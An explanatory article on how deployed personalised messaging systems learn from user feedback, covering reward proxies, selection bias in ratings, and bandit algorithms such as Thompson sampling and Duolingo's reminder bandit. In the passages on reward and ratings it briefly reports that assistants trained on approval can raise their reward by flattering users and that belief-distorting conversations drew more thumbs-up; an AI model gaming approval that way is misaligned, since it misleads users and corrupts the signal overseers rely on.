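# Learning from User Feedback in Deployed Personalised Messaging Systems

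## What an adaptive messaging system is and how it learns

An adaptive messaging system is software that sends messages to individuals and uses people's responses, such as opens, ratings, replies and unsubscribes, to change its later messages. The messages may be medicine reminders, app notifications, email subject lines, coaching texts or an assistant's replies. An ordinary mailing list does not adapt to responses.

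By late 2026, adaptive messaging systems included assistants that contact people unprompted. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up within six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its rival, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that learn what matters to a user and find ways to help before the user asks.

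A simple hypothetical example is a walking app that sends each user one message a day, chosen from four kinds: feedback on progress, the benefits of walking, the harms of inactivity, and comparison with other people. The app has two parts. Its message generator produces the text, either from prewritten templates or with a language model. Its selection policy is the rule that determines which message, if any, each person gets and when.

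The example closely follows a study by Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*. They ran a messaging app with these four kinds of message for four weeks with 54 active participants, mostly young adults at universities.

### One message round the learning loop

The learning loop is the intended cycle of sending messages, recording responses, updating the system and sending again. For example, an app might be about to message a user called Ines at five o'clock on a Tuesday.

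The system starts by recording the context. Ines has walked 3,100 steps today, she opened two of her last five messages, and this morning she rated her confidence about walking at 40 out of 100. The app's designers decided which of these facts to collect, and Ines supplied the confidence rating herself. In the Hofer study, participants supplied nearly all of the context by filling in a short daily survey and writing a few lines about their day before any message arrived.

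Next the generator produces candidates, and the selection policy gives each one a probability.

| Kind | Candidate text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress feedback | You have walked 2,000 more steps this week than last. | 0.50 |
| Benefits of walking | Twenty minutes outside now may help you sleep tonight. | 0.30 |
| Comparison with others | Most people in your group have reached today's goal. | 0.15 |
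| Costs of inactivity | Long evenings in a chair are hard on your heart. | 0.05 |

People do much of the work at this stage. Psychologists wrote the templates that Hofer and colleagues used. When a language model writes the messages, someone still has to write its instructions and read samples of its output. News sites divide the work similarly. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that chose the top story on Microsoft's MSN homepage from a few dozen articles that editors had already picked.

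The policy then picks a message at random according to the probabilities, and this evening it picks the comparison message. Sending a message partly to learn its effect, even though another currently looks better, is called exploration. The probabilities typically come from a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result of only that option. Nobody approves the individual message, although people can overrule the software. For example, MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story in place.

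Delivering messages reliably is often difficult. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth. Every morning, its software made a schedule for the full 70 days of the trial, so a phone that missed an update could still follow the previous day's schedule. If the software could not make a schedule, it used a coin toss to decide whether to send each prompt.

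Ines opens the message after twenty minutes. The app waits until midnight and then logs the context, the message, the response and the probability of 0.15 in one row. It waits until a fixed time because learning from each response as it arrived would make messages that draw quick reactions look better than messages that draw slow ones. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of fast clicks on clickbait, which can tilt a system towards clickbait for a while.

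The system logs the response as a reward, the number it is trained to increase. In the walking app, the reward is 1 if the user opens the message before midnight and 0 if not. This reward measures engagement, meaning actions on a message or app that software can count, such as opens, clicks, replies and time spent. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, which here is for Ines to walk more and be healthier as a result. A person chose this reward, and that choice determines what every later update trains the system to do.

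The 0.15 is the propensity, the recorded probability with which the system chose the message it sent. Over a hundred evenings like this one, the app would send a comparison message on about fifteen. Dividing the reward from each of those fifteen by 0.15 makes them represent all hundred, so analysts can estimate how a policy of always sending comparisons would have done without running it. The estimate is only reliable if the log is correct, and Agarwal and colleagues list several ways it can be wrong. For instance, when an editor overrode the MSN software, a typical system recorded the editor's story with a probability that belonged to a different choice.

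The system then updates its estimates of what works. How often this happens varies widely between systems. MSN released a new model every five minutes because news goes out of date quickly, while Oralytics updated on Sunday mornings.

Last, somebody tests the new version and decides whether to release it. For the walking app, an engineer might first estimate from the log how the new policy would have performed, then try it on a random share of users. A product lead and a psychologist would review the results before everyone gets it. The weekly updates in Oralytics, by contrast, took effect automatically, because the trial's funder required the team to register the intervention in advance and ad hoc changes by staff would have made the results hard to replicate. The team used its judgement earlier, when designing the algorithm and its fallback rules. Agarwal and colleagues place the safeguard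 after release. Their software compares a live policy's results with what the previous best policy would have achieved, so that a policy that falls too far behind can be rolled back.

### Which message, what wording, and whether to send

The phrase "learning what works", often used to describe adaptive messaging systems, covers separate problems. A system may learn how to handle one while its handling of the others stays fixed.

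The walking app as described so far learns only which kind of message to choose. The Hofer study measured the effects of that choice and of the wording separately. Each day the app randomly assigned each participant to one of five methods. Some methods used fixed templates, with the kind of message picked at random or by a bandit. In others, a language model wrote the text, and either the bandit or the model picked the kind. Participants rated the messages for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Templates averaged 2.62 when the kind was picked at random and 2.76 when the bandit picked it. Messages written by the language model averaged 3.79, whether the model or the bandit picked the kind. The language model's wording therefore raised ratings by about one point, while learned selection added little that the study could detect.

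That point can't be credited to learning, though, because the language model was the same on the last day as on the first. The interviews suggest that its messages did better mainly because they took up what participants had just written about their day. The messages were also longer, and Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), who analyse the same data in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, concede that length alone may have made a message seem more personal. For a system to learn wording from feedback, past reactions have to reach the language model, either as text in its instructions or through further training, which often uses a reward model that predicts how people will respond to a new message.

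An adaptive messaging system may also have to decide whether to send anything. An app that writes to Ines every day cannot learn that sending nothing would serve her better, because its log contains no days without a message. This decision was the main problem for Oralytics. Twice a day, ahead of the participant's usual brushing time, it decided whether to send a prompt, with the aim of not wearing people out. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook's software first decides whether a notification should appear inside Facebook and then, separately, whether to push it to the person's phone. A system that counted only clicks would have little reason to hold back. Facebook's software predicts, among other things, both the chance of a click and the chance that the push will lead the person to turn push notifications off.

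A system can learn when to send messages as well as what to say in them. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a trial that enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users. The trial compared an algorithm that adapted both timing and content against random nudges, fixed rules and no nudges.

### One person's history or everyone's

The app could learn about Ines from her responses alone, but she provides little data. In a month she receives seven or eight messages of each kind. Suppose she opens 30% of one kind and 40% of another. With eight messages of each kind, the sampling error on each rate is around 16 percentage points, so the app can't reliably detect the real difference of 10 points. Ten thousand users receive about 75,000 messages of each kind in the same month, which reduces the error on the average rate to a fraction of a point.

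This is why most small deployments pool data across users. Oralytics had 79 participants and 140 decisions per participant, and Trella and colleagues fitted one shared model to everybody's data while accepting that the participants probably differed. Hofer and colleagues used a bandit in two of their methods, and in each they ran a single bandit across all users. Pooling also helps with new users, who have no history to learn from.

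A pooled model cannot tailor its choices to the individual unless it lets context change them. Oralytics did this by making the estimated benefit of a prompt depend on facts such as recent brushing and whether the person had used the app the day before. The formula that Song and colleagues print for the bandit in the walking study does not allow this. It calculates the expected rating as the sum of one term for the person's context and one for the kind of message. Because the context term adds the same amount to all four kinds, it can make the model expect a higher rating from Ines than from somebody else, but it cannot change which kind ranks highest. A bandit built exactly to that formula learns one ranking for the whole group, which may partly explain why the study's bandit gained so little over random choice.

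A language model offers a simple way to adapt messages to each user. One of the five methods included the participant's own recent messages and ratings in the model's instructions. It had the highest average, 3.89, though the study could not distinguish this from the 3.79 for the language model without history. Nothing learned this way carries over to other users. The method can be combined with a pooled model, which chooses the kind of message while the user's history guides the wording.

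### When the loop reinforces itself

A learning loop corrects its mistakes only if they keep showing up in the data. Suppose that in the app's first week most comparison messages happen to go out during a rainy spell, and people open 2 of 20. A policy with no exploration stops sending them, so their record stays at 2 out of 20 permanently while the favoured kinds keep collecting opens. This is a self-reinforcing loop, an unintended cycle in which a system's earlier choices shape the data or the users so that those choices look better than they are. On the data side, Agarwal and colleagues write that a system that does not explore "will reinforce its own biased decisions."

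The mix of users can change too. If people who dislike the message the app sends most often mute the app, the users who remain are the ones who like it. The open rate then rises even though the messages are no better.

A system that does not learn can also produce a narrow log. With no constraint on its choice, the language model in the Hofer study picked the benefits of exercise 60 to 70% of the time, while the bandits spread their choices more evenly. A selection policy later trained on the language model's log would have far less evidence about the other three kinds.

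Exploration does not help with the loop's other weakness, the gap between reward and benefit. Even if the walking app explored perfectly, its updates would favour whatever raises opens, and a teasing first line raises opens whether or not anyone goes for a walk. Similarly, an assistant trained on its users' approval can increase its reward by flattering them.

*NudgeRank* (2024) shows how far apart the two quantities can be. It describes a health app that sent daily activity nudges to 84,764 people for twelve weeks. They walked 6.17% more than a matched group that got no nudges. But people who opened three or more nudges averaged 4,445 steps a day, 78% more than the 2,491 averaged by people who opened none. Presumably the nudges didn't cause most of that difference, because people who walk a lot are more likely to open messages about walking. A team that looked only at openers would overestimate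 the effect of its messages many times over.

Ratings have the same problem in a milder form. The bandits in the walking study learned from how participants rated the messages, not from how far they walked, so the ratings cannot establish whether the messages helped. Only 28 people completed matching surveys on their motivation before and after the study. At the end, they agreed slightly more that exercise is a waste of time, but the change was not statistically significant after Song and colleagues corrected for the number of questions, and exam season may have contributed to it.

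A better reward is sometimes available. Oralytics based its reward on brushing quality, measured directly by a sensor in the toothbrush, and adjusted it for the effect of today's prompt on later days. Without such a sensor, a team can still check the proxy against a slower measure. At MSN, the software raised clicks on one part of the homepage by more than 25% over two weeks, while visits per reader and visit length held steady or improved. These still measure engagement, but they are harder to raise with a misleading headline.

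## What user feedback measures and what it misses

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a star rating or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a team interprets as a judgement, such as a click, a reply or an unsubscribe. Both kinds are proxies, and a system trained on any of these signals also learns that signal's typical error.

### The signals compared

| Signal | Volume | Delay | Cost | Typical error |
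|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reactions | Often under 1% of messages | Seconds to minutes | Very low | People who react differ from people who don't |
| Written comments and corrections | Low on forms, high in conversations | Minutes to days | Somebody, or a model, must read them | A complaint may concern one detail or one person's taste |
| Opens and clicks | A yes or no for every message | Minutes to hours | Very low | Habit, curiosity and automatic opens look like interest |
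| Replies | Low for reminders, high for assistants | Minutes to days | Interpretation | "OK" may mean thanks, or a wish to end the exchange |
| Mutes and unsubscribes | At most one or two per person | Days to months | The system may lose the user | Most annoyed people do nothing |
| Short surveys | As many as the team dares to ask | Seconds to days | Interruption | Wording changes the answers |
| Measured outcomes | Continuous with a sensor, otherwise sparse | Hours to months | Devices or tests | Many other things affect the outcome |

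Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers pressed them on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Ratings also record whether the user approved at that moment, which can differ from whether the response served their interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings that users gave Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

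A written correction is more useful than a button press because it can specify what to change. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 400 AI answers and had a small language model revise them. The model repaired 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it.

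Comments are a less reliable measure of overall satisfaction. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) reports that, in a survey about tutorials, 46% of people who left a negative comment still gave a score above 9, compared with 85% of those who left a positive comment.

Opens and clicks are plentiful but easy to misinterpret. Email senders usually detect an open when the recipient's mail program loads a tiny image, but some programs load images even if nobody reads the message.

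Mutes and unsubscribes are much rarer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop attended by academics and staff from seven large platforms. On most of the platforms, a few percent of users at most used the controls over what they see. Defaults strongly affect how people's settings end up. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Young users also told Meta that changing their notification settings was overwhelming. The fact that someone hasn't muted messages is therefore weak evidence that they welcome them.

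Measured outcomes come closest to what a health app is meant to improve, but they have gaps too. A phone left on a desk misses the steps its owner takes, and a sensor in a pill bottle's cap can detect that someone opened the bottle but not whether they took a pill. The outcomes that matter most, such as lower blood pressure, may take months to appear, which is too slow to guide a system that updates every week.

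### Selective response

Suppose an app sends a message to 1,000 people, and 600 are satisfied with it while 400 are not. If 5% of the satisfied people and 1% of the dissatisfied people press a feedback button, the app collects 30 positive reactions and 4 negative ones. Approval appears to be 88%, although only 60% of recipients are satisfied. Sending the message to a million people would reduce the random error, but measured approval would still be 88%.

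A team that knows the two response rates can correct for this by dividing each count by its rate. The 30 positive reactions represent 30 / 0.05 = 600 people and the 4 negative ones represent 4 / 0.01 = 400, which gives 60% again. The result is imprecise because each negative press counts for 100 people. If chance had produced two negative presses instead of four, the corrected figure would be 75%, and with six it would be 50%.

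The probability that a user will press a button is harder to find out than the propensity of a message. An app knows the propensity because its own policy set it, but no one sets the probability of a press, and the app can't infer it from the counts alone. Every row below produces the same counts, 30 positive and 4 negative reactions from 1,000 people.

| True approval | Satisfied people who press | Dissatisfied people who press |
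|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.57% |

The counts of positive and negative ratings give the team two equations with three unknowns: the true approval rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If response depended only on something the app records, such as age, the team could correct for it by reweighting the age groups. Reweighting fails when satisfied and dissatisfied people of the same age respond at different rates.

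Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested corrections on AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored. By those scores, 62% of the answers counted as good. They simulated users who were up to ten times more likely to react to a bad answer than to a good one. The estimated share of good answers was 26% from the raw feedback. Reweighting by topic raised it only to 38%, because unhappy users still responded more within each topic. Adding a rough assumption about response rates raised it to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

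That assumption was close to the rates built into the simulation, so the test shows that the correction works when the assumption is about right. A wrong assumption can make the estimate less accurate. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that unhappy users respond about 2.5 times as often as happy ones. In the example above, happy users respond five times as often as unhappy ones, so the same assumption would raise an estimate that is already too high, from 88% to 95%.

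Raw user feedback can understate or overstate quality. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system where raw feedback implied 34% quality but the corrected estimate was 83%; the case comes from a disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. On Facebook, by contrast, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, according to a 2022 internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, though some of that gap may reflect real satisfaction.

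A team could measure true approval for one batch of messages by surveying 200 randomly chosen recipients and following up with them until nearly all have answered. It could then use that figure to calculate the response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan expect these rates to hold for new versions of a system as long as the buttons stay the same, but they did not test this on real users.

Prompting people for feedback changes who answers. In October 2019, the video game store Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, compared reviews written just before and just after that point for 315 games. After Steam introduced the prompt, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just past the three-hour mark as just before it. The jump in the share of positive reviews at that mark was also 6.6 percentage points larger than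 it had been before the prompt.

The score built from the prompted reviews also became less responsive. A rating label with fixed boundaries responded to 42% of the downturns that appeared in reviews from the first two hours of play before the change, and 12% afterwards. The reviews still held about as much information, because there were enough extra reviews to make up for each one responding less, but the old boundaries no longer suited the new scores. Similarly, if a messaging team retires any message below 80% approval, that rule could almost never apply once the app starts asking for ratings.

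### What people would have done anyway

A person who opens an app after a message might have opened it without one. Suppose the walking app messages 1,000 people at noon and 300 of them open it within the hour. Of 1,000 similar people who get no message, 280 open it anyway, because they check their steps at lunch. In the same comparison at three o'clock, 150 people open the app after a message and 90 open it without one.

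The noon messages added 20 opens and the three o'clock messages added 60, but a system that counts every open after a message will choose noon, because 300 opens followed the noon messages and only 150 followed the three o'clock ones. The same mistake affects who gets messages. Keen users open the app often whether or not they get a message, so the system credits the most opens to messages that change behaviour the least.

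Counting only opens within five minutes would remove some coincidences, but it would also exclude people who respond slowly and still count many people who open the app at lunchtime anyway. To estimate how many opens the messages add, a team needs a random group that gets no message. Some notification platforms now use this added effect to choose what to send. Outcomes such as walking have the same problem, since people walk more on a sunny Saturday whether or not they get a message.

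### Surveys and predicted answers

Item-level surveys ask about one specific item, for example whether a post was worth the reader's time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the main advantage of these surveys is that the platform chooses whom to ask, typically at random. A small number of heavy users therefore cannot dominate the results as they dominate clicks. People can still ignore the question, so the surveys reduce selective response but do not eliminate it.

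The wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made the reader angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

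Surveys reach few people, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered, and some then use the predictions to rank content. One platform reported that, as of 2024, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, and higher in certain cases. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the item with the higher prediction in a random pair gets the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

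The predictions are weak partly because the same person might answer differently tomorrow. They can still improve the average over millions of choices, but they cannot establish whether Ines liked Tuesday's message. Several platforms also noted that one model could predict well for some kinds of content or user and badly for others, so its errors may mostly affect particular groups.

### Feedback in follow-up messages

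People who use AI assistants often react to a response in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label sentiment in developers' follow-up messages. It found sentiment in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Negative sentiment was seven times as common as positive. In a sample, 75% of the labels matched those of human readers. The model at first labelled pasted error logs as anger, so the researchers used another model to remove the logs. Developers who expressed more positive sentiment were slightly more likely to keep using the assistant (correlation 0.15).

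Feedback is far more common under a broader definition. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also counted rephrased requests, corrections and requests for clarification. They labelled 109 public conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, detected 36% of this feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Praise was also a doubtful signal, because some users praised the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused.

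Both studies checked their software against labels from people who read the text, and a reader can only label what the text shows. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used a harder standard, the users' own reports. In 107 ChatGPT conversations, 17.8% of the users' messages followed an answer that the user had marked as dissatisfying, so a detector that flagged messages at random would be right about 17.8% of the time. Averaged over strict and lenient settings, the best detectors were right about 33% of the time when they flagged a message, and GPT-5.1 was right 26% of the time. The data set is small, but the result suggests that many dissatisfied users carry on without showing it.

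Changes of subject caused some of the errors. For example, a programmer who moved on to the next piece of code looked like they had given up on the last answer. Comparing each message with the user's previous one helped some detectors considerably, because a sudden change of style can be revealing. One user wrote a full phrase to ask for an Instagram bio, then followed up with just "SHORTER".

Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is once a system has found it. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite criticised answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch. A scoring model rated the version that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when it was also given the complaint. Liu and colleagues concluded that the feedback is a noisy signal.

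Don-Yehiya and colleagues put much of the blame on the scoring. In their test on real conversations, a larger model resolved 89% of complaints when it was given them and 70% when it was not. When only the response written with the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model picked that response just 34% of the time. The judge was given the original question without the complaint, so its input often didn't show what the user had wanted. The figures from real conversations call for caution because another model decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed with a human's only modestly more than expected by chance. Feedback also helped on the planted errors, where agreement was high.

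Some of the apparent noise is personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the complaints, and it classified 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Many of the others resembled a request for a vegan recipe after receiving one for pasta. An adaptive messaging system can use both kinds of complaint if it stores them separately. The vegan request belongs in that user's history, because adding it to a shared model's training data would push the model towards suggesting vegan recipes to everyone.

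### What ratings of single messages miss

Even an accurate rating of every message can miss effects that build up over many messages. For example, a user might find each of seven reminders in one day pleasant but still mute the app because there were so many.

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a difference between single messages and overall impressions. Ninety people recalled five moments from the past week and rated the exercise messages that a language model would have sent them at those moments. Four of the model's eight configurations included the person's scores on a short personality questionnaire. In every configuration the model could also send nothing, and participants received about 26 messages each on average.

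Users did not rate individual personality-informed messages detectably differently from other messages. But users who happened to receive a larger share of personality-informed messages had more favourable overall impressions on 14 of 17 measures. Most of the positive ratings were roughly 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale in the quarter of users with the largest share than in the quarter with the smallest.

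Hofer and colleagues suggest that a consistently familiar tone may build rapport gradually, but their study supports this idea only weakly. Participants rated hypothetical messages in a single session. The shares ranged only from 40% to 57%, or about 10 to 15 messages out of 26. They also were not assigned at random, so something else about the participants or their situations could have affected both the share and the ratings.

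A firmer result is that for nearly every measure, 54% to 81% of the variation in ratings lay between people rather than between messages, so a rating depends more on who gives it than on what they are rating. If a system happens to send comparison messages mostly to generous raters, those messages will look good. The usual remedy is to subtract each person's average rating, which leaves only the differences between their ratings of different messages. But if months of considerate messages have raised Ines's opinion of everything the app sends, subtracting her average removes that gain from the data.

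Detecting such a gain requires asking many people about the whole experience and comparing groups that received different versions for weeks or months. Platforms at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that most ranking changes affected overall satisfaction too little to detect reliably. In 2018, a major change to Facebook's ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, which would be too small to detect in a health app with a few hundred users.

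## How bandit algorithms choose which message to send

Once a team has chosen a reward, it needs a rule for picking the next message based on past responses. The simplest rule, called a greedy policy, is to send whichever message has the best record so far. A few unlucky sends can stop this policy from learning.

Suppose an app has used message A for a long time, and people open it 12% of the time. The app then tries a new message, B, whose true open rate is 20%, on ten people. There is a 38% chance that at most one of them opens it. B's observed open rate would then be 10% or 0%, so the greedy policy would go back to A for good, just as the walking app without exploration stopped sending comparison messages after a rainy week.

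Early good luck can also keep a greedy policy on an inferior option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the system tries the 70% option first and it succeeds twice, its estimated success rate will probably stay above the starting guess of 50% for the other two, in which case the system never tries them.

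One remedy is to send a random message a fixed share of the time, say 10%, and otherwise send the one that has performed best so far. This policy, called epsilon-greedy, keeps learning but wastes much of its exploration. In another example from Russo and colleagues, option X has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, option Y 400 times in 1,000 and option Z twice in 5. Y is almost certainly not the best, while Z might be, yet epsilon-greedy explores them equally often.

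### The contextual bandit problem

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set the problem out formally for stories on Yahoo's front page. The same outline fits messages. At each decision:

1. The system observes which messages are available and, for each one, a list of numbers x that describes the person, the situation and the message. This is the context.
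2. It picks one message, the action a.
3. It receives a reward r for that message and no information about what the others would have earned.
4. It updates its estimates using x, a and r.

Regret measures how much reward the system loses by not knowing the best message from the start. Over T decisions, it is defined as:

regret = expected total reward from the best message in each context − expected total reward from the messages the system picked

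With open rates of 12% for A and 20% for B, each send of A adds 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 to the regret. A greedy policy stuck on A loses 8 opens per 100 messages for as long as it runs. A good bandit algorithm explores enough to learn that B is better and then mostly sends B, so its average regret per message shrinks towards zero.

A team running a live system can't calculate its regret, because that would require the true open rates. Researchers use regret in proofs and simulations.

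### Thompson sampling, step by step

Thompson sampling sends each message with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the data so far. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials, and researchers then largely ignored it for decades. Interest revived after studies such as Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* found it highly competitive with the alternatives.

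Suppose people have opened message A 12 times in 100 sends and message B 2 times in 10. The app has to describe both its best guess about each open rate and its uncertainty. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the usual tool is the Beta distribution, a curve over all rates between 0 and 1 with two parameters. If the app starts by treating every rate as equally likely (a uniform prior, or Beta(1, 1)), it adds each open to the first parameter and each failure to open to the second:

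- A: Beta(1 + 12, 1 + 88) = Beta(13, 89)
- B: Beta(1 + 2, 1 + 8) = Beta(3, 9)

The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both parameters. That gives 13/102, or about 13%, for A and 3/12, or 25%, for B. The app has far more evidence about A, whose true rate probably lies between 7% and 20%. B's could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 52%.

To choose a message, the app:

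1. draws one random rate from each distribution, for example 14% for A and 21% for B;
2. sends the message with the higher draw, here B;
3. records whether the person opened it, and adds 1 to the matching parameter of the message it sent.

Russo and colleagues stress that each draw is a plausible open rate, not a simulated open. On another evening the app might draw 13% for A and 9% for B, and send A. Over many draws, B comes out higher 83% of the time, even though the app has barely tried B.

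One more send of B changes the odds as follows.

| | B's distribution | B's mean | Chance of choosing B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the send | Beta(3, 9) | 25% | 83% |
| The person opens it | Beta(4, 9) | 31% | 93% |
| The person ignores it | Beta(3, 10) | 23% | 80% |

A already has 100 results, so another send of A would move the chance by about two percentage points at most. If B's good start was luck and people open only 5 of its next 50 sends, its distribution becomes Beta(8, 54), with about the same mean as A's. The app then picks each message about half the time.

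This is how Thompson sampling avoids the waste in epsilon-greedy. In the example with options X, Y and Z, it would choose X about 82% of the time, Z about 18% and Y almost never.

### Adding context, and the alternative of confidence bounds

The example so far treats everybody alike. The linear version estimates each message's expected reward as a weighted sum of the facts in the context. Suppose x is 1 if Ines has walked more than usual today and 0 if she hasn't, and the app currently works with these formulas:

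- benefits of walking: 0.22 + 0.02x
- comparison with others: 0.10 + 0.20x

The benefits message has the higher expected open rate on a quiet day (22% against 10%), but the comparison message leads on an active day (30% against 24%). Context can change the ranking here because each kind of message has its own weight on x.

Thompson sampling works as before, except that the app draws weights instead of open rates. It keeps a joint distribution over all the weights, usually a multivariate normal. For each decision, it draws one set of weights, uses them to calculate every message's expected reward, and sends the message with the highest one. It then updates the distribution with the user's response.

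A bandit needs more data to learn separate weights for each kind of message. The bandit in the walking study used three facts about each person, so letting each fact affect the four kinds of message differently would have added nine weights. In a later analysis, Song and colleagues found little evidence that these facts changed which kind of message people preferred, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

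Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved the first guarantee for this method in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*. If the linear formula is right, then with high probability the regret after T decisions with d weights is at most proportional to d^1.5 × √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of decisions doubles the limit on total regret, so it halves the limit on average regret per message. Doubling the number of weights multiplies both limits by about 2.8.

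An upper-confidence-bound rule handles uncertainty without random draws. It gives each message the highest reward that the data make plausible, and sends the message with the highest such bound. In the version by Li and colleagues, LinUCB, the score is:

score = estimated reward + α × uncertainty of the estimate

The uncertainty is large when the system has few results from similar situations, and α sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. In an offline test on 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer.

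In the example with messages A and B, the plausible rates run up to about 20% for A and 52% for B, so an upper-confidence-bound rule would send only B until more than twenty people in a row had ignored it. Thompson sampling would send A about one time in six even at the start.

Fixed and random choice both learn well in theory, but random choice has a practical advantage for messaging. A fixed choice gives the chosen message a propensity of 1 and all the others 0, so the log can't be reweighted to estimate how another policy would have done. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers of adaptive health interventions often rely on Thompson sampling, partly because it suits this kind of later analysis.

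### Messages that wear out or don't apply

A reminder's open rate changes as the system keeps sending it, but the standard bandit assumes that the rate stays the same. A joke that gets Ines out of the door on Monday may annoy her by Thursday, yet a standard bandit that has found the best message keeps sending it.

Repetition also distorts the comparison between messages. A new template first goes to people who have never seen it, so its early average overstates how well it will do later. The average for a frequently used template includes many repeat sends to people who have grown tired of it, so it understates how well the template would do if it were paused for a while.

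Another problem is that some messages suit only some users. A message about a 30-day streak makes sense only for people who have one, and those people are likely to use the app whatever it sends. A bandit that compared raw response rates would therefore favour the streak message.

In 2019, the language-learning app Duolingo built a bandit that handles both "sleeping" and "recovering" options. Its engineers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described it in a 2020 paper, *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. A sleeping option is sometimes unavailable. A recovering option loses value when the system uses it and regains that value while it goes unused.

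Duolingo previously picked each learner's daily practice reminder at random from a pool of prewritten templates. To improve on this, its engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over about five weeks. The reward was a completed lesson. Duolingo's public dataset includes the template used and whether the learner responded within two hours.

The data confirmed the engineers' guess that templates work better on learners who haven't seen them before. The best template also depended on the language. "Time for [language]" did very well with people learning Chinese but usually wasn't the best choice for people learning English.

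According to Yan's *Push Notifications*, the algorithm scores a template by taking the average reward when Duolingo used it and subtracting the average reward when Duolingo used another template. It counts only occasions when the template was eligible. Suppose learners eligible for a streak reminder complete a lesson 60% of the time after receiving it and 59% of the time after receiving another reminder. The streak reminder scores 1 percentage point. If the equivalent rates for a general reminder are 20% and 17%, it scores 3 points and ranks higher, despite its much lower completion rate.

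The algorithm then subtracts a penalty if the learner has seen the template recently:

adjusted score = score − γ × 0.5^(days since last use / h)

Here γ is the penalty immediately after use, and h is the half-life, the number of days the penalty takes to halve. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how learners forget words. With illustrative values of 4 points for γ and 10 days for h, the general reminder recovers as follows.

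| Days since this learner got the general reminder | Penalty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A streak reminder that the learner hasn't seen for months has a score of 1 point, so it would rank above the general reminder for the first ten days and below it afterwards.

In live tests from around 2020, the algorithm raised Duolingo's daily active users by 0.5%, completed lessons by 0.4% and retention of new users by 2%. The algorithm chose among human-written templates, and the tests measured use of the app, not how much language people learned. The score compares each reminder only with other reminders, so it can't show whether sending nothing would have done as well.

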